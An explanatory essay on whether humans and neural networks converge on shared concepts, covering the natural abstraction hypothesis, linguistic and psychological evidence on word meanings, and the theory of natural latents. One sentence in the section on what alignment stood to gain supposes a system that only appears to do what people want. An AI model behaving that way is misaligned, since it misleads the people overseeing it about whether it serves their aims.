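# Do Different Minds Arrive at the Same Concepts, and Does AI Alignment Depend on It?

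## The question and why alignment researchers ask it

A concept is a way of grouping or summarising things that a mind uses to predict and reason. Someone who has the concept "cow", for example, can see a cow's head over a fence and expect hooves on the other side. People teach each other concepts with surprisingly little effort. An adult points at a cow and says "cow", and a toddler standing nearby points at a different cow and asks "cow?" The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave this example of what he and David Lorell wanted to explain in the discussion under their post *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024).

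A single example does not determine what a word covers. The toddler could have taken "cow" to mean any animal, anything brown, anything in a field or that one particular cow, but did not. Wentworth's explanation is that toddlers have already sorted much of what they see before they hear the word, so they only have to match it to one of a fairly small number of existing groups. This does not explain where the groups come from. Cows may form a group in the world that anything learning about farms would find. Or the toddler and the adult may sort things alike mainly because they have nearly the same brain. Studying a machine of a different design that learned to predict the same farmyard would help distinguish these explanations, if researchers could find out whether it had formed the same category.

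Researchers in this debate describe people and machines in largely the same terms. Each has a *world model*, an internal model it uses to predict what it will observe. A world model contains *latent variables*, quantities that the learner infers rather than observes. For example, people see brown and white patches, hear a low noise, and infer a kind of animal, "cow", that accounts for both. On this view, many concepts are latent variables, and learning a word means attaching a sound to one of them. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol is telling a story and says that the fox jumped. Alice and Bob each update some variable in their own world model. The two variables may differ in internal form, yet Alice and Bob mostly agree on what happened to the fox. Mental content is *interoperable* if two minds can match it up like this, at least approximately.

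Current AI systems are built on neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between these units until the network does well on its data. Programmers don't write a definition of "cow" into the network. When it processes a photograph of a cow, the pattern of activity across its units is its *representation* of the photograph. *Interpretability* researchers try to explain, in terms people understand, what a network computes internally. *Alignment* is the wider task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend.

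### Three claims about a shared concept

Someone who calls "cow" a shared concept may be claiming any of the following:

- People share it.
- Neural networks trained on human data, such as photographs that people took and text that people wrote, share it too.
- Any capable mind would share it, whatever its body or design, provided it had enough to do with cows.

Evidence for the first claim is easy to find, but we can infer little from it about the other two. People have similar brains, senses and needs, so their agreement could come from these similarities as easily as from the world. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's research programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) treat similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general. They expect psychology to be more useful for showing that some concept is *not* universal.

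A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) brought up traditional Polynesian navigation, which Edwin Hutchins discussed in a 1995 book. A navigator sailing from one island to another imagines a third island and tracks its position against the stars during the journey. The third island is sometimes entirely imaginary, yet some Western anthropologists took it for an emergency refuge. The navigators had extreme difficulty with the bird's-eye maps that modern sailors use. Both groups of sailors had human brains and an ocean to cross, but they used different tools and methods.

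People chose what networks learn from, so networks are weaker evidence for the third claim than their lack of brains and bodies might suggest. Another commenter on the 2021 post noted that a network trained to predict English captions for pictures will do best by adopting the categories of English speakers. Such a network would learn the concept "cow" even if no alien ever did. The commenter saw this as a reason for optimism about alignment. Some sceptics go further and deny that alignment needs the third claim.

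Inference in the opposite direction works better. If every capable mind with enough experience of cows would form the concept of a cow, then people would, and so would a sufficiently capable network with the right data. A group of people who lack a concept therefore counts against its being universal, unless they also lacked the relevant experience. Wentworth accepts this exception. A prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island would probably never encounter snow or use the concept, and he does not think this counts against snow being a universal concept.

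A claim that different minds reach the same concept needs to state which learners and data it covers. Within that range, a concept is *convergent* if learners of different designs reach it independently, and *contingent* if a learner reaches it only with a particular body, architecture, goal or training data. "Cow" could easily be convergent among mammals that live near farms and contingent over a wider range of learners.

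### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth has given the most developed argument for something like the third claim. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the observation that several kinds of network trained for predictive power represent "tree" very simply, by the activity of one unit or one channel, or by a particular direction in the joint activity of a few units. Good prediction alone does not guarantee this. A simulation that followed every molecule in a forest would predict the forest as well as anything could, and it would contain all the trees, but no single quantity in it would stand for "tree".

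His explanation was that real learners have limited capacity and must summarise, and that some summaries are much better than others because of how influence travels through the world. Most of the detail in a tree has no predictable effect on anything distant. The exact positions of its molecules disturb the nearby air, but the air's random motion then obscures the effect. A learner can keep only the tiny fraction of the information that is relevant far away and still predict distant things. The introductory site AISafety.info illustrates the saving with a wheel. Describing it atom by atom would take more than 10^26 numbers, but a handful, covering its shape and how it turns, is enough to work out how it affects other things. Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, not the movement of each hair, and an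 animal with quite different goals would need the same information. Learners with different purposes would therefore end up keeping similar information.

In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test this idea under the name *natural abstraction hypothesis* ("abstraction" here means a summary that discards detail). He divided the hypothesis into three parts:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system itself holds the information that is relevant far away.
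- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regarded the first two parts as empirical and the third as more mathematical, because it required proving which learners must find which summaries in which environments. His goal was an algorithm, which he called an "abstraction thermometer", that would identify the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard format. Researchers could then apply it to the real world and check whether it found familiar human concepts.

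Some of the three parts may be true and others false. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, gives the example of a gas in a container. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles carry all the information that anyone can use to predict its motion. This holds equally for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas. The example strongly supports abstractability, but it leaves open whether a given mind would think about gases at all, and whether everyday concepts resemble the energy of a gas. One commenter on the 2021 post proposed a rough test for the second point, which is that a natural concept should depend mostly on the thing it summarises and hardly at all on the history or biology of those who use it. "Tree" plausibly passes, but "justice" is more doubtful, since human ideas of justice probably owe a good deal to innate social instincts.

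The convergence part also contains several claims, which Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish. One is that most learners draw on the same small stock of information and ignore the rest. Another is that this stock comes in separate items. They explain this with a rotating gear, for which one learner might track the speed of rotation *ω* and the temperature *T*. A second learner could instead track a mixture *aω + bT*, and varying *a* and *b* gives an endless family of slightly different summaries, all made from the same information. If minds worked with such mixtures, two of them could draw on the same stock and still have no concept in common. Wentworth claims that the usable summaries are roughly discrete, so a near match is enough to identify one. Two people may have coarser or finer notions of snow, but he does not expect their notions to differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

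The remaining claims are about which minds use natural abstractions. General-purpose minds should be able to learn any natural abstraction that becomes relevant to them, unless it is too complex for them to hold. Humans and machine-learning models should both be among the minds that use natural abstractions, but it is unclear which others are. The three reviewers report that Wentworth's guess was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include evolved brains and trained networks. In his slides for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he stated the hypothesis fairly mildly, as covering "most human concepts" and a wide range of architectures. The version on AISafety.info extends to alien superintelligences.

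The commenter who raised the point about captions accepted the "useful abstraction hypothesis", which says that good small summaries of the world exist. The commenter rejected the "unique abstraction hypothesis", which says that each phenomenon has only one natural summary, so two minds cannot both do well with different ones. Competing schools within a science, each with its own workable theory of the same thing, seemed to the commenter to count against uniqueness. Most of the benefit for alignment comes from uniqueness, because a network full of excellent summaries that match none of ours would satisfy the useful abstraction hypothesis and still be hard to read.

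Chan, Lang and Jenner think a weak form of the hypothesis is clearly true, since most ways of discarding information are useless and no reasonable learner would adopt them. They consider it an open question how much different learners overlap, and they regard the evidence from networks as mixed. AISafety.info says the data from humans, some animals and current AI systems are consistent with the hypothesis, but that there are no data from generally superhuman systems. This consistency is weak evidence, because all these systems learned about the same planet and many of the artificial ones learned about it from people.

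### What alignment stood to gain

If AI systems use our concepts, people may be able to read their thoughts and give them goals in those terms. The unsigned research page *Convergence of abstractions* makes both points. People care about families, apples and music, and would not know how to state their wishes as arrangements of particles, so an AI system needs sufficiently precise versions of the same concepts to act on those wishes. An interpretability researcher who wants to translate a network's internal activity also needs human concepts to translate it into. Wentworth's plan, as quoted by a commenter on *The Plan*, combines the two aims. It is to get interpretability to work reliably, look through the AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, and redirect the system's search towards that target. In *Alignment By Default*, he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive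 systems would end up with a simple representation of human values, but only about a 10% chance that the whole route would produce an aligned AI in the short term. He mainly expected it to fail by producing a system that only appears to do what people want. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest that if the hypothesis is false, researchers may need to put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts.

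### The 2024 proposal

Reading networks turned out to be hard, and by 2024–2025 different teams that mapped the same AI were reporting different results, according to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In their June 2024 proposal, Wentworth and Lorell argued that interpretability is hard because researchers are trying to translate a network's concepts into human concepts without a precise account of what human concepts are. They proposed to study human concepts through word meanings. Speakers must be able to share a word's meaning, and children must be able to learn it from a few examples, so the possible meanings should form a fairly small class of latent variables. With a mathematical description of that class, researchers would know what to look for in a network. Wentworth and Lorell sketched two toy models using a condition they call a natural latent, and acknowledged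 that the models covered very little of language.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised an objection that Wentworth counted among the most useful he had received in four years of work on natural abstractions. Byrnes doubted that anyone could characterise these latent variables except as whatever the human brain's learning algorithm produces. He listed words, such as "behind" and "contaminate", whose meanings seem to presuppose a human-like viewer or a creature with preferences. Wentworth accepted some of the examples and resisted others. He then suggested, as a small project, that someone go through a very large number of natural-language examples and guess "which semantics would/wouldn't be convergent across minds in our environment". The phrase "in our environment" specifies the data but leaves open which minds to compare.

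Checking such a guess for one concept involves roughly these steps:

1. Choose the concept and fix the sense of the word. "Cow" can mean the species, the adult female or an insult, and these need not stand or fall together.
2. State the range of learners and data. "Any mind" is too vague to test. "Image networks that learned from farm videos without captions" is specific enough.
3. Find out whether people share the concept, for instance whether children learn the word quickly and whether other languages have an equivalent.
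4. Look for a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Two learners can make the same predictions with different latent variables, so the argument has to show why these two would have the same one.
5. Ask what the concept depends on besides the thing it describes, such as a point of view, a sense organ, a need or a social instinct. Each dependence narrows the range of minds that would share it.
6. Compare trained networks with one another and with people, and discount any agreement that shared human data could explain.
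7. Search for the concept inside a particular network and test whether the network actually uses it. The same search may turn up concepts for which people have no word.
8. Work out what an alignment plan would do with the result. Some plans need a network to share concepts such as "harm" or "consent", and a firm result about "cow" would not be much help to them.

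## What words show about the concepts people share

Researchers cannot compare two people's concepts directly, so they rely on behaviour, and words provide the most plentiful evidence. If people learn a word quickly, apply it to new things in the same way and seldom misunderstand each other, they probably associate similar concepts with it. A concept is *linguistically validated* when we take it to be shared on these grounds.

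Inferring concepts from words assumes that children form latent variables first and attach words to them afterwards. In the discussion under *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Steven Byrnes argued that nearly all the learning happens in the first stage, and that people's concepts match because their brains run almost the same learning algorithm in similar surroundings. Wentworth agreed that there are two stages but wanted to use words as evidence about the variables formed in the first.

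### The counting argument

Wentworth and Lorell's main evidence is how few examples children need. Suppose that a child's visual input is a string of one million bits, and that any yes-or-no function of this input could be the meaning of a word. The possibilities multiply as follows:

- One million bits can form 2^1,000,000 different inputs.
- A yes-or-no function gives an answer for every one of these inputs, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions.
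- Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits of information, which in this case is 2^1,000,000 bits.

Telling the child whether an input counts as "cow" supplies at most one bit of information, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. That number has more than 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

With only three black-or-white pixels, there are eight possible images and 2^8 = 256 functions that assign yes or no to each image. Each labelled image halves the number of functions that remain, so after seven images the learner still has two, which disagree about the eighth. If every function is equally likely, labelled examples give no information about images the learner has not seen. Children do extend words to things they have not seen, so they cannot be treating every function as an equally good candidate.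 Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the set of possible word meanings must be at least exponentially smaller than the set of variables in a person's world model.

One example can be enough to teach a word if the word has few enough possible meanings. If a child has already sorted animals into 1,000 groups that hardly overlap, an adult who points at a cow and names it picks out one of those groups, which gives the child about ten bits of information.

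A commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* objected that the set of possible meanings could still be immense if children and adults have similar *priors*, meaning similar expectations about which meanings are likely before they hear any examples. The commenter compared this to a game in which Alice has to find Bob somewhere in the galaxy and Bob can send only a very short message. "The moon" is enough, because both come from Earth and know that the moon has only one habitable base. Bob could have directed Alice to any other point in the galaxy with a longer message. Someone who watched only a few rounds would wrongly conclude that there were few places to hide.

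Identifying a meaning with prior probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, even if infinitely many other meanings are possible. For a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, that is about ten bits. Wentworth accepted the basic point and revised his claim to say that the set of meanings "with significant prior probability" is small, but said he was unsure how to make this precise.

The revised claim still helps someone looking for human concepts in a network, because they can ignore the unlikely meanings. But it makes fast learning weaker evidence for convergence, since the priors that children share with adults may reflect the human brain rather than groups that are well separated in the world. Another commenter stressed that newborns already have brains shaped by millions of years of evolution. A customer in an unfamiliar kind of shop can pick up a tool without knowing its name or purpose,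 and a baby reaches for objects rather than random parts of the background. A learner without this evolutionary history might not find the same meanings likely.

The need to communicate may also produce agreement. One commenter suggested that people describe the world in objective terms, rather than purely from their own viewpoint, largely because this helps them talk to others. On this view, speakers have adjusted their words until people with quite different perspectives could use them. Some of the agreement we observe would then result from conversation, and a learner that only had to predict its own observations might never reach it.

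### Concepts without words

Vocabulary is also an incomplete record of what people think. Another commenter on the proposal distinguished three classes of concept, each much smaller than the one before, and accused Wentworth and Lorell of blurring them:

- **All human concepts.** Some of these may be very hard to put into words. A participant in the same discussion gave thoughts about tying knots as a possible example.
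- **Concepts that people can communicate.** English speakers understand "the day after tomorrow" without difficulty, although English has no everyday single word for it. German has one, *übermorgen*.
- **Concepts with a settled word.** "Cow" and "tomorrow" belong here.

Wentworth's reply defended the post's provocative tone and did not address the distinction. A footnote in the post partly addresses it by extending "word" to any "atom of natural language", including short phrases. Even so, a study of vocabulary samples only the smallest class. A language may lack a word for something its speakers can think about and describe. Speakers may also use one word for two things they can easily tell apart. Both can mislead researchers who compare languages.

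### Agreement between languages

The boldest claim about shared word meanings is that most or all languages have words for the same few dozen simple meanings, called *semantic primes*. It comes from the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a linguistic theory that Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard developed. The primes include "someone", "good", "want", "know", "because" and "not". According to the theory, they can't be defined in simpler terms, but every other meaning can be defined with them. Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), who support the theory, report in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* that linguists have found the primes in more than 90 languages.

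Linguists define other words through *reductive paraphrase*. The linguist chooses a word, collects examples that use it in the same sense, and drafts a paraphrase using primes as far as possible. A paraphrase of "lie" might be: someone said something to someone else, this person knew that it was not true, and this person wanted the other to think that it was true. The linguist then substitutes the paraphrase for the word in the examples, checks that the meaning and its implications are preserved, and removes anything unnecessary. If a paraphrase gets too long, it may include a few words that are not primes, if they are simpler than the word being defined. The result should be easy to translate. Warlpiri, an Australian language, has no dedicated colour words and so no direct equivalent for "colour", but a translator could translate a paraphrase of it.

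Critics of the theory question how its supporters establish that a language has a prime. Words in different languages seldom match in all their uses, so supporters look for one sense of a local word that matches. With several senses to choose from, they may find a match in almost any language, which makes it hard to say what would count as a failure. Critics also object that judging a paraphrase depends heavily on the analyst's intuition. Baartmans and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has no strict formal rules and that an expert may spend weeks or months on one word.

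They tried to make it more objective by scoring paraphrases automatically. One of their scores measures how much a paraphrase helps a language model guess the missing word in a passage. They also found that paraphrases built from primes translated better than dictionary definitions into less widely documented languages. This fits the theory, but short, common words would probably translate better than dictionary prose even if they were not universal. A successful paraphrase of "cow" also would not show that people think of cows that way, since a child can recognise a cow on sight without being able to define it.

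In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared vocabularies statistically. They reasoned that if vocabularies mirror natural divisions that everyone perceives, words and their translations should match closely in meaning. They tested this for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages by comparing each word's *semantic neighbourhood*, the set of words closest to it in meaning. Two words align well if the neighbours of one translate into the neighbours of the other. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations aligned best, and words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts much less well. Alignment was higher between languages whose speakers were close in culture, history or geography.

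Family relations matched better across languages than natural kinds such as animals, probably because the method compares a word's relations to other words and not the things that speakers apply it to. "Four" comes between "three" and "five" in every language that counts this far. "Cow" might be close to "milk" in one language and to "wealth" in another, although speakers of both would point at the same animals. Wentworth made a similar complaint about computational work on meaning in general, which he said derives meaning from a body of text and so includes neither the real world nor mental content. Thompson and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that associations differ between cultures, but weaker evidence that people in those cultures group things differently.

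Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, later found a pattern that could account for both the agreement and the differences. They trained language models on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages, and separately on essays written for an English test by 38,500 native speakers of the same languages. Speakers of different languages differed less in how they related meanings within a domain than between domains. For example, speakers of two languages might relate foods to one another in much the same way but differ in how they relate food to religion. Concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones, but both varied more as the geographical, environmental and cultural distance between speakers grew.

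### One word for two things

Translations of the same text allow a more direct comparison, because matching sentences describe the same things. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages*, used Bible translations to study 83 concepts. They started with an English word, such as "belly", and found the verses that contain it. In another language's translation of those verses, they looked for the strings of letters that most consistently appeared where English had "belly". They then searched from those strings back to English. If this second search found only "belly", the two languages matched. For Swahili, it also found "womb", because the Swahili word *tumbo* covers both. Yoruba similarly has a single word, *irun*, for hair and wool.

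A linguist checked the results for "bird" in 1,331 languages. The match was one-to-one in 687 of them, or 52%. In another 579, the local word also covered something closely related, such as a dove or flying. The method failed in 11, and in the remaining 54 the word had a second, unrelated meaning. In Adioukrou, for example, the string for "bird" can also mean hitting. This doesn't show that Adioukrou speakers have a single concept for birds and hitting. Likewise, Swahili speakers can use *tumbo* for both a womb and a belly, but that doesn't establish that they fail to distinguish the two.

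Liu and colleagues went on to define the *stability* of a concept as the proportion of paths from it that lead back to it:

stability = (paths that return to the starting concept) / (all paths from the starting concept)

"Bird" was stable, while paths from "mercy" often ended at "pity" or "poor". Of the concepts that scored at least 0.6, the threshold for stability, 88% were concrete, but only 65% of the concrete concepts were stable. These figures cover 69 of the 83 concepts and leave out those that were neither clearly concrete nor clearly abstract. Many of the concrete concepts fell below the threshold because of ordinary extensions of meaning. For example, languages often connect "moon" with "month", "ear" with "hear", and "mouth" with "entrance". Low stability scores therefore overstate how much the underlying concepts differ.

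Agreement between languages can be misleading too, because languages in contact influence one another. The Tagalog words *dila* and *wika* can each mean both "tongue" and "language", as Spanish *lengua* does, and Tagalog was in close contact with Spanish for centuries. The word for "tongue" in Standard Malay, a relative of Tagalog, does not also mean "language". A pattern shared by neighbouring languages may therefore have arisen only once. Liu and colleagues recognise that their choice of text and their reliance on English as the starting point are also limitations. Bible translators also had to find some wording for every concept in the text, whether or not speakers already had that concept.

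### Colour words as efficient compression

Colour is a useful case because researchers can show everyone the same samples. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colour chips. Some of the languages had only a few basic colour words, and many had a single word for green and blue. Yet languages with a similar number of colour words often divided the chips in similar ways.

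In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby explained this pattern as efficient compression. A larger colour vocabulary lets a listener work out more exactly which colour the speaker means, but it is also more complex. Let *M* be what the speaker has in mind, *W* the word and *U* the colour. The complexity of a vocabulary is then *I(M;W)*, the amount of information that the word carries about what the speaker has in mind. Its accuracy is *I(W;U)*, the amount of information that the word carries about the colour. An efficient vocabulary makes the following quantity as small as possible:

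*I(M;W) − β I(W;U)*

The number *β* sets how much complexity is worth accepting for greater accuracy. Zaslavsky and her colleagues found that real colour vocabularies come close to the theoretical optimum, and that different languages correspond to different values of *β*.

If this account is right, people can have different colour vocabularies without seeing colours differently or dividing them arbitrarily. It also means that people converge on a limited family of good sets of colour words, which vary in size, rather than on a single best set. The calculation relies on a model of human colour perception, so the best categories would generally be different for a creature or camera with different sensors.

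### Agreement between speakers of one language

People who speak the same language differ more in their concepts than they tend to realise. Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), asked 1,799 people in the United States about ten common animals or ten American politicians. Each person received one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most were not guessing.

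The researchers then estimated the number of distinct patterns of answers for each word, using a statistical method that groups people who answered alike and favors having few groups. Before taking into account any answers from *n* people, the method assigns a probability of 1/*n* to everyone being in one group and 1/*n*! to each person being in a separate group. With about 90 people per word, the second probability is close to zero. Despite this preference for few groups, the method found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals, and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

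Marti and colleagues also reported an average reliability of 50% between different people, with a range of 33% to 62%, and took this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. This measure is hard to interpret, because on a question with two possible answers, random pairs of people must agree about half the time or more on average, so 33% cannot be a simple rate of agreement. The grouping analysis does not depend on the reliability figure.

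In a second experiment with a different task, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. The answers also show more clearly what people disagreed about. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

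The experiments measured what people associate with an animal and how much weight they give to its features, so people could still agree about which animals are seals. One person may compare a penguin with a whale because both swim, and another may compare it with a chicken because both are birds, yet both people would pick out the same animals as penguins at a zoo. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* describes the theory, associated with the psychologist Hampton, that concepts are based on *prototypes*, sets of features that determine how typical an example is. On that theory, people could differ over how typical a penguin is and still all call it a bird. People do disagree about which things a word covers, but mainly with unusual examples. Marti and colleagues cite a 1973 study by William Labov, who varied the height and width of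 vessels and found that people drew the line between cups and bowls in different places.

Marti's participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. Across most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds to agree, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. This weakens one of our grounds for calling a concept linguistically validated. If people do not notice when their concepts differ, a smooth conversation is only weak evidence that the concepts match.

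People might disagree about some cases because those cases are borderline. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), tried to separate this from real differences between people's concepts. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces, one feature at a time, and pass the faces on to the next person. Some tried to make a face as happy as possible, others as sad as possible, and others as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces for six emotions.

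People disagreed most about whether an emotion was positive or negative when the face was ambiguous. The average distance between two people's ratings was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, compared with 0.72 for happy faces and 0.71 for sad ones. But when people rated how happy a face was, they differed more over clearly happy faces than over ambiguous ones. They differed less when the label was obviously wrong, as when they rated how sad a happy face was. People seem to largely agree on which labels don't fit a happy face, but differ over how well "happy" describes it. Some of this pattern could reflect how people used the sliding scale, although the researchers adjusted for each person's habits.

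### What a well-validated concept would have to show

Taken separately, these kinds of evidence are easy to misread. A stronger case that people share a concept would include all of the following, though it would leave open whether other learners share it too:

- **Agreement about clear cases, including near misses.** People should pick out the same penguins from photographs that also contain puffins and other seabirds. Asking whether a penguin resembles a whale tests something else.
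- **Fast learning of a new word.** Learners who see one or two examples of a made-up word should extend it in the same way. They should also do much better than learners who have to find an arbitrary grouping of the same objects, since otherwise the task may just be easy.
- **Equivalents in languages that are neither related nor in contact.** Researchers should compare the things that speakers apply the word to, as with colour chips, as well as the words near it in a text. Where one word covers two things, they should check whether speakers sort those things separately.
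- **Little disagreement beyond people's own inconsistency.** If one person gives the same answer twice and another consistently gives a different one, measurement error does not explain the difference.
- **A stated boundary.** "Cup" may be well validated for ordinary teacups and poorly validated for wide, shallow vessels.

Even for "bird", translation is only partial evidence of a shared concept. Many languages have a close counterpart to the word, but that doesn't show exactly which animals their speakers include. The Book of Leviticus, for example, lists the bat among the birds.

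## When two learners must arrive at the same concept

Two learners who agree about every cow they meet might still be using different latent variables to predict which things are cows. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a similar problem about scientific theories famous.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for latent variables that escape this problem. They imagine two ideal statistical reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about part of their environment. Alice does not know what latent variables Bob uses, but she wants to know which of her own he could calculate from his, whatever his are. The answer is her *natural latents*, the latent variables that satisfy two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

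### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a container holds gas at an even temperature, and consider two chunks of the gas that are well apart. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be the exact states of all the molecules in each chunk. Someone who finds fast molecules in one chunk will expect fast molecules in the other, so the two states are related. But for someone who already knows the temperature, the details of one chunk are no further help in predicting the other. Temperature therefore *mediates* between the chunks. In general, a latent variable *Λ* mediates between two parts if they are independent once *Λ* is known:

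*P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)*

Temperature also satisfies *redundancy*, because a thermometer in either chunk would give the same reading. In the exact case, there are two functions *f₁* and *f₂* such that

*Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)*

Real cases are approximate, so the theory measures how far they are from exact. The *conditional entropy* *H(Λ | X₁)* is the average number of bits that someone who knows *X₁* would still need to identify *Λ*. Redundancy holds approximately if this number is small for each part.

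With more than two parts, redundancy can be weak or strong. Under weak redundancy, an observer can still recover the latent variable when any one part is missing. Strong redundancy requires that any single part is enough. A thousand rolls of a loaded die are only weakly redundant, because any 999 of them give a good estimate of how the die is loaded but a single roll does not. Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping the rolls into two sets of 500, either of which gives roughly the same estimate.

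Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete state of one chunk of gas mediates between the two chunks, because someone who knows everything about that chunk can learn nothing more about it from the other. The number seven is redundant, because anyone can recover it from anything. Mediation ensures that a latent variable contains enough information to explain how the parts are related, and redundancy excludes anything specific to one part.

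### Why the two conditions produce agreement

Suppose that Bob has some latent variable that mediates between the chunks, and that Alice has one she could recover from either chunk. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent variable must then be a function of Bob's. For the exact case, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Alice can calculate her latent variable from the first chunk or from the second, and she always gets the same answer.
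2. Suppose we learn the value of Bob's latent variable. Because it mediates, the two chunks are now independent, and so are Alice's two calculations.
3. Two independent quantities can be certain to agree only if neither of them varies. If the first calculation could still give either 20 or 21 degrees, the second would sometimes give the other answer.
4. Alice's latent variable therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

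If both learners' latent variables satisfy both conditions, the argument works in both directions. Alice may think in Celsius and Bob in Fahrenheit, but each can calculate the other's value. In the approximate case, someone who knows Bob's latent variable needs at most *ε₁ + 2ε₂* more bits on average to identify Alice's, where *ε₁* is the error in mediation and *ε₂* is the error in redundancy.

No other latent variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use the complete state of the first chunk as his latent variable, or of the second, since each mediates. To be safe, Alice needs a latent variable that he could calculate from either chunk, which is what redundancy requires.

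The theorem is only about what Bob could calculate, and being able to calculate a concept is weaker than sharing it. If he keeps track of every molecule, the temperature is a function of what he knows, but he may never work it out. Alice's concept is then interoperable with Bob's world model even though he has not formed it. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that he would form it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it when predicting one part from another. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from every part, so a learner that must handle missing or faulty inputs has a reason to track it.

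Stronger results exist for particular kinds of network. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that deep linear networks, which are a simplified kind, learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and training data. The result depends on the usual training method, because most networks that fit the data equally well do not match in this way. They also find at least six ways the agreement can break down. For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a linear relation between a model's internal activity and the underlying concepts, on the assumption that the text so far almost determines which concepts apply.

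### A coin with one of two biases

A small example shows how the bound works. A bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10%. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it five times, and then five more times. Alice's latent variable is which coin was drawn, and it takes one bit to state.

Mediation holds exactly. If the first batch is mostly heads, the second will be too with a probability of about 98.3%. But for someone who knows the coin favours heads, the probability is 99.1% regardless of the first batch. Redundancy holds approximately. The majority result in either batch identifies the coin 99.1% of the time, leaving about 0.043 bits of uncertainty on average. Anyone whose latent variable mediates exactly could therefore use it to identify Alice's coin with at most 2 × 0.043 = 0.086 bits of uncertainty.

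Suppose Bob remembers every flip in the first batch. His latent variable mediates, and he can work out Alice's with 0.043 bits of uncertainty remaining, which is within the bound. But Alice cannot reconstruct his list of flips from her latent variable. Translation works in only one direction because Bob's latent variable is not redundant, since the second batch does not reveal the order of heads and tails in the first.

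If the coins instead land heads 60% and 40% of the time, mediation still holds exactly, but the majority result in a batch of five identifies the coin only 68% of the time. About 0.87 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty remain, so the guarantee is almost useless. Longer batches would restore the guarantee. Whether a latent variable is natural therefore depends on how much evidence each part contains. This is also true of the gas, since one molecule's speed is very weak evidence of the temperature.

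Wentworth and Lorell's example uses a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The latent variable is whether most of the flips in the first batch are heads. Someone who has seen only the second batch is uncertain about this by 0.058 bits on average, which gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. The exact bias would be a poor latent variable, because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. Alice and Bob can be confident of sharing the fact that the coin favours heads, but not the precise bias.

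Earlier versions of the theory allowed latent variables like the exact bias. They used *stochastic* natural latents, which only require that, given either part, the other adds no information about the latent variable. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) illustrated how these differ from *deterministic* natural latents, using two batches of 200 tosses of a coin with its exact bias written on a label. The full label is approximately a stochastic natural latent, because the two batches give about equally good estimates of it. The label's first binary digit, which indicates roughly whether the coin favours heads, is also a deterministic natural latent, because either batch nearly determines it. When Wentworth and Lorell presented *Natural Latents* on the Alignment Forum, they said they had switched to deterministic latents because these give a cleaner guarantee of translation.

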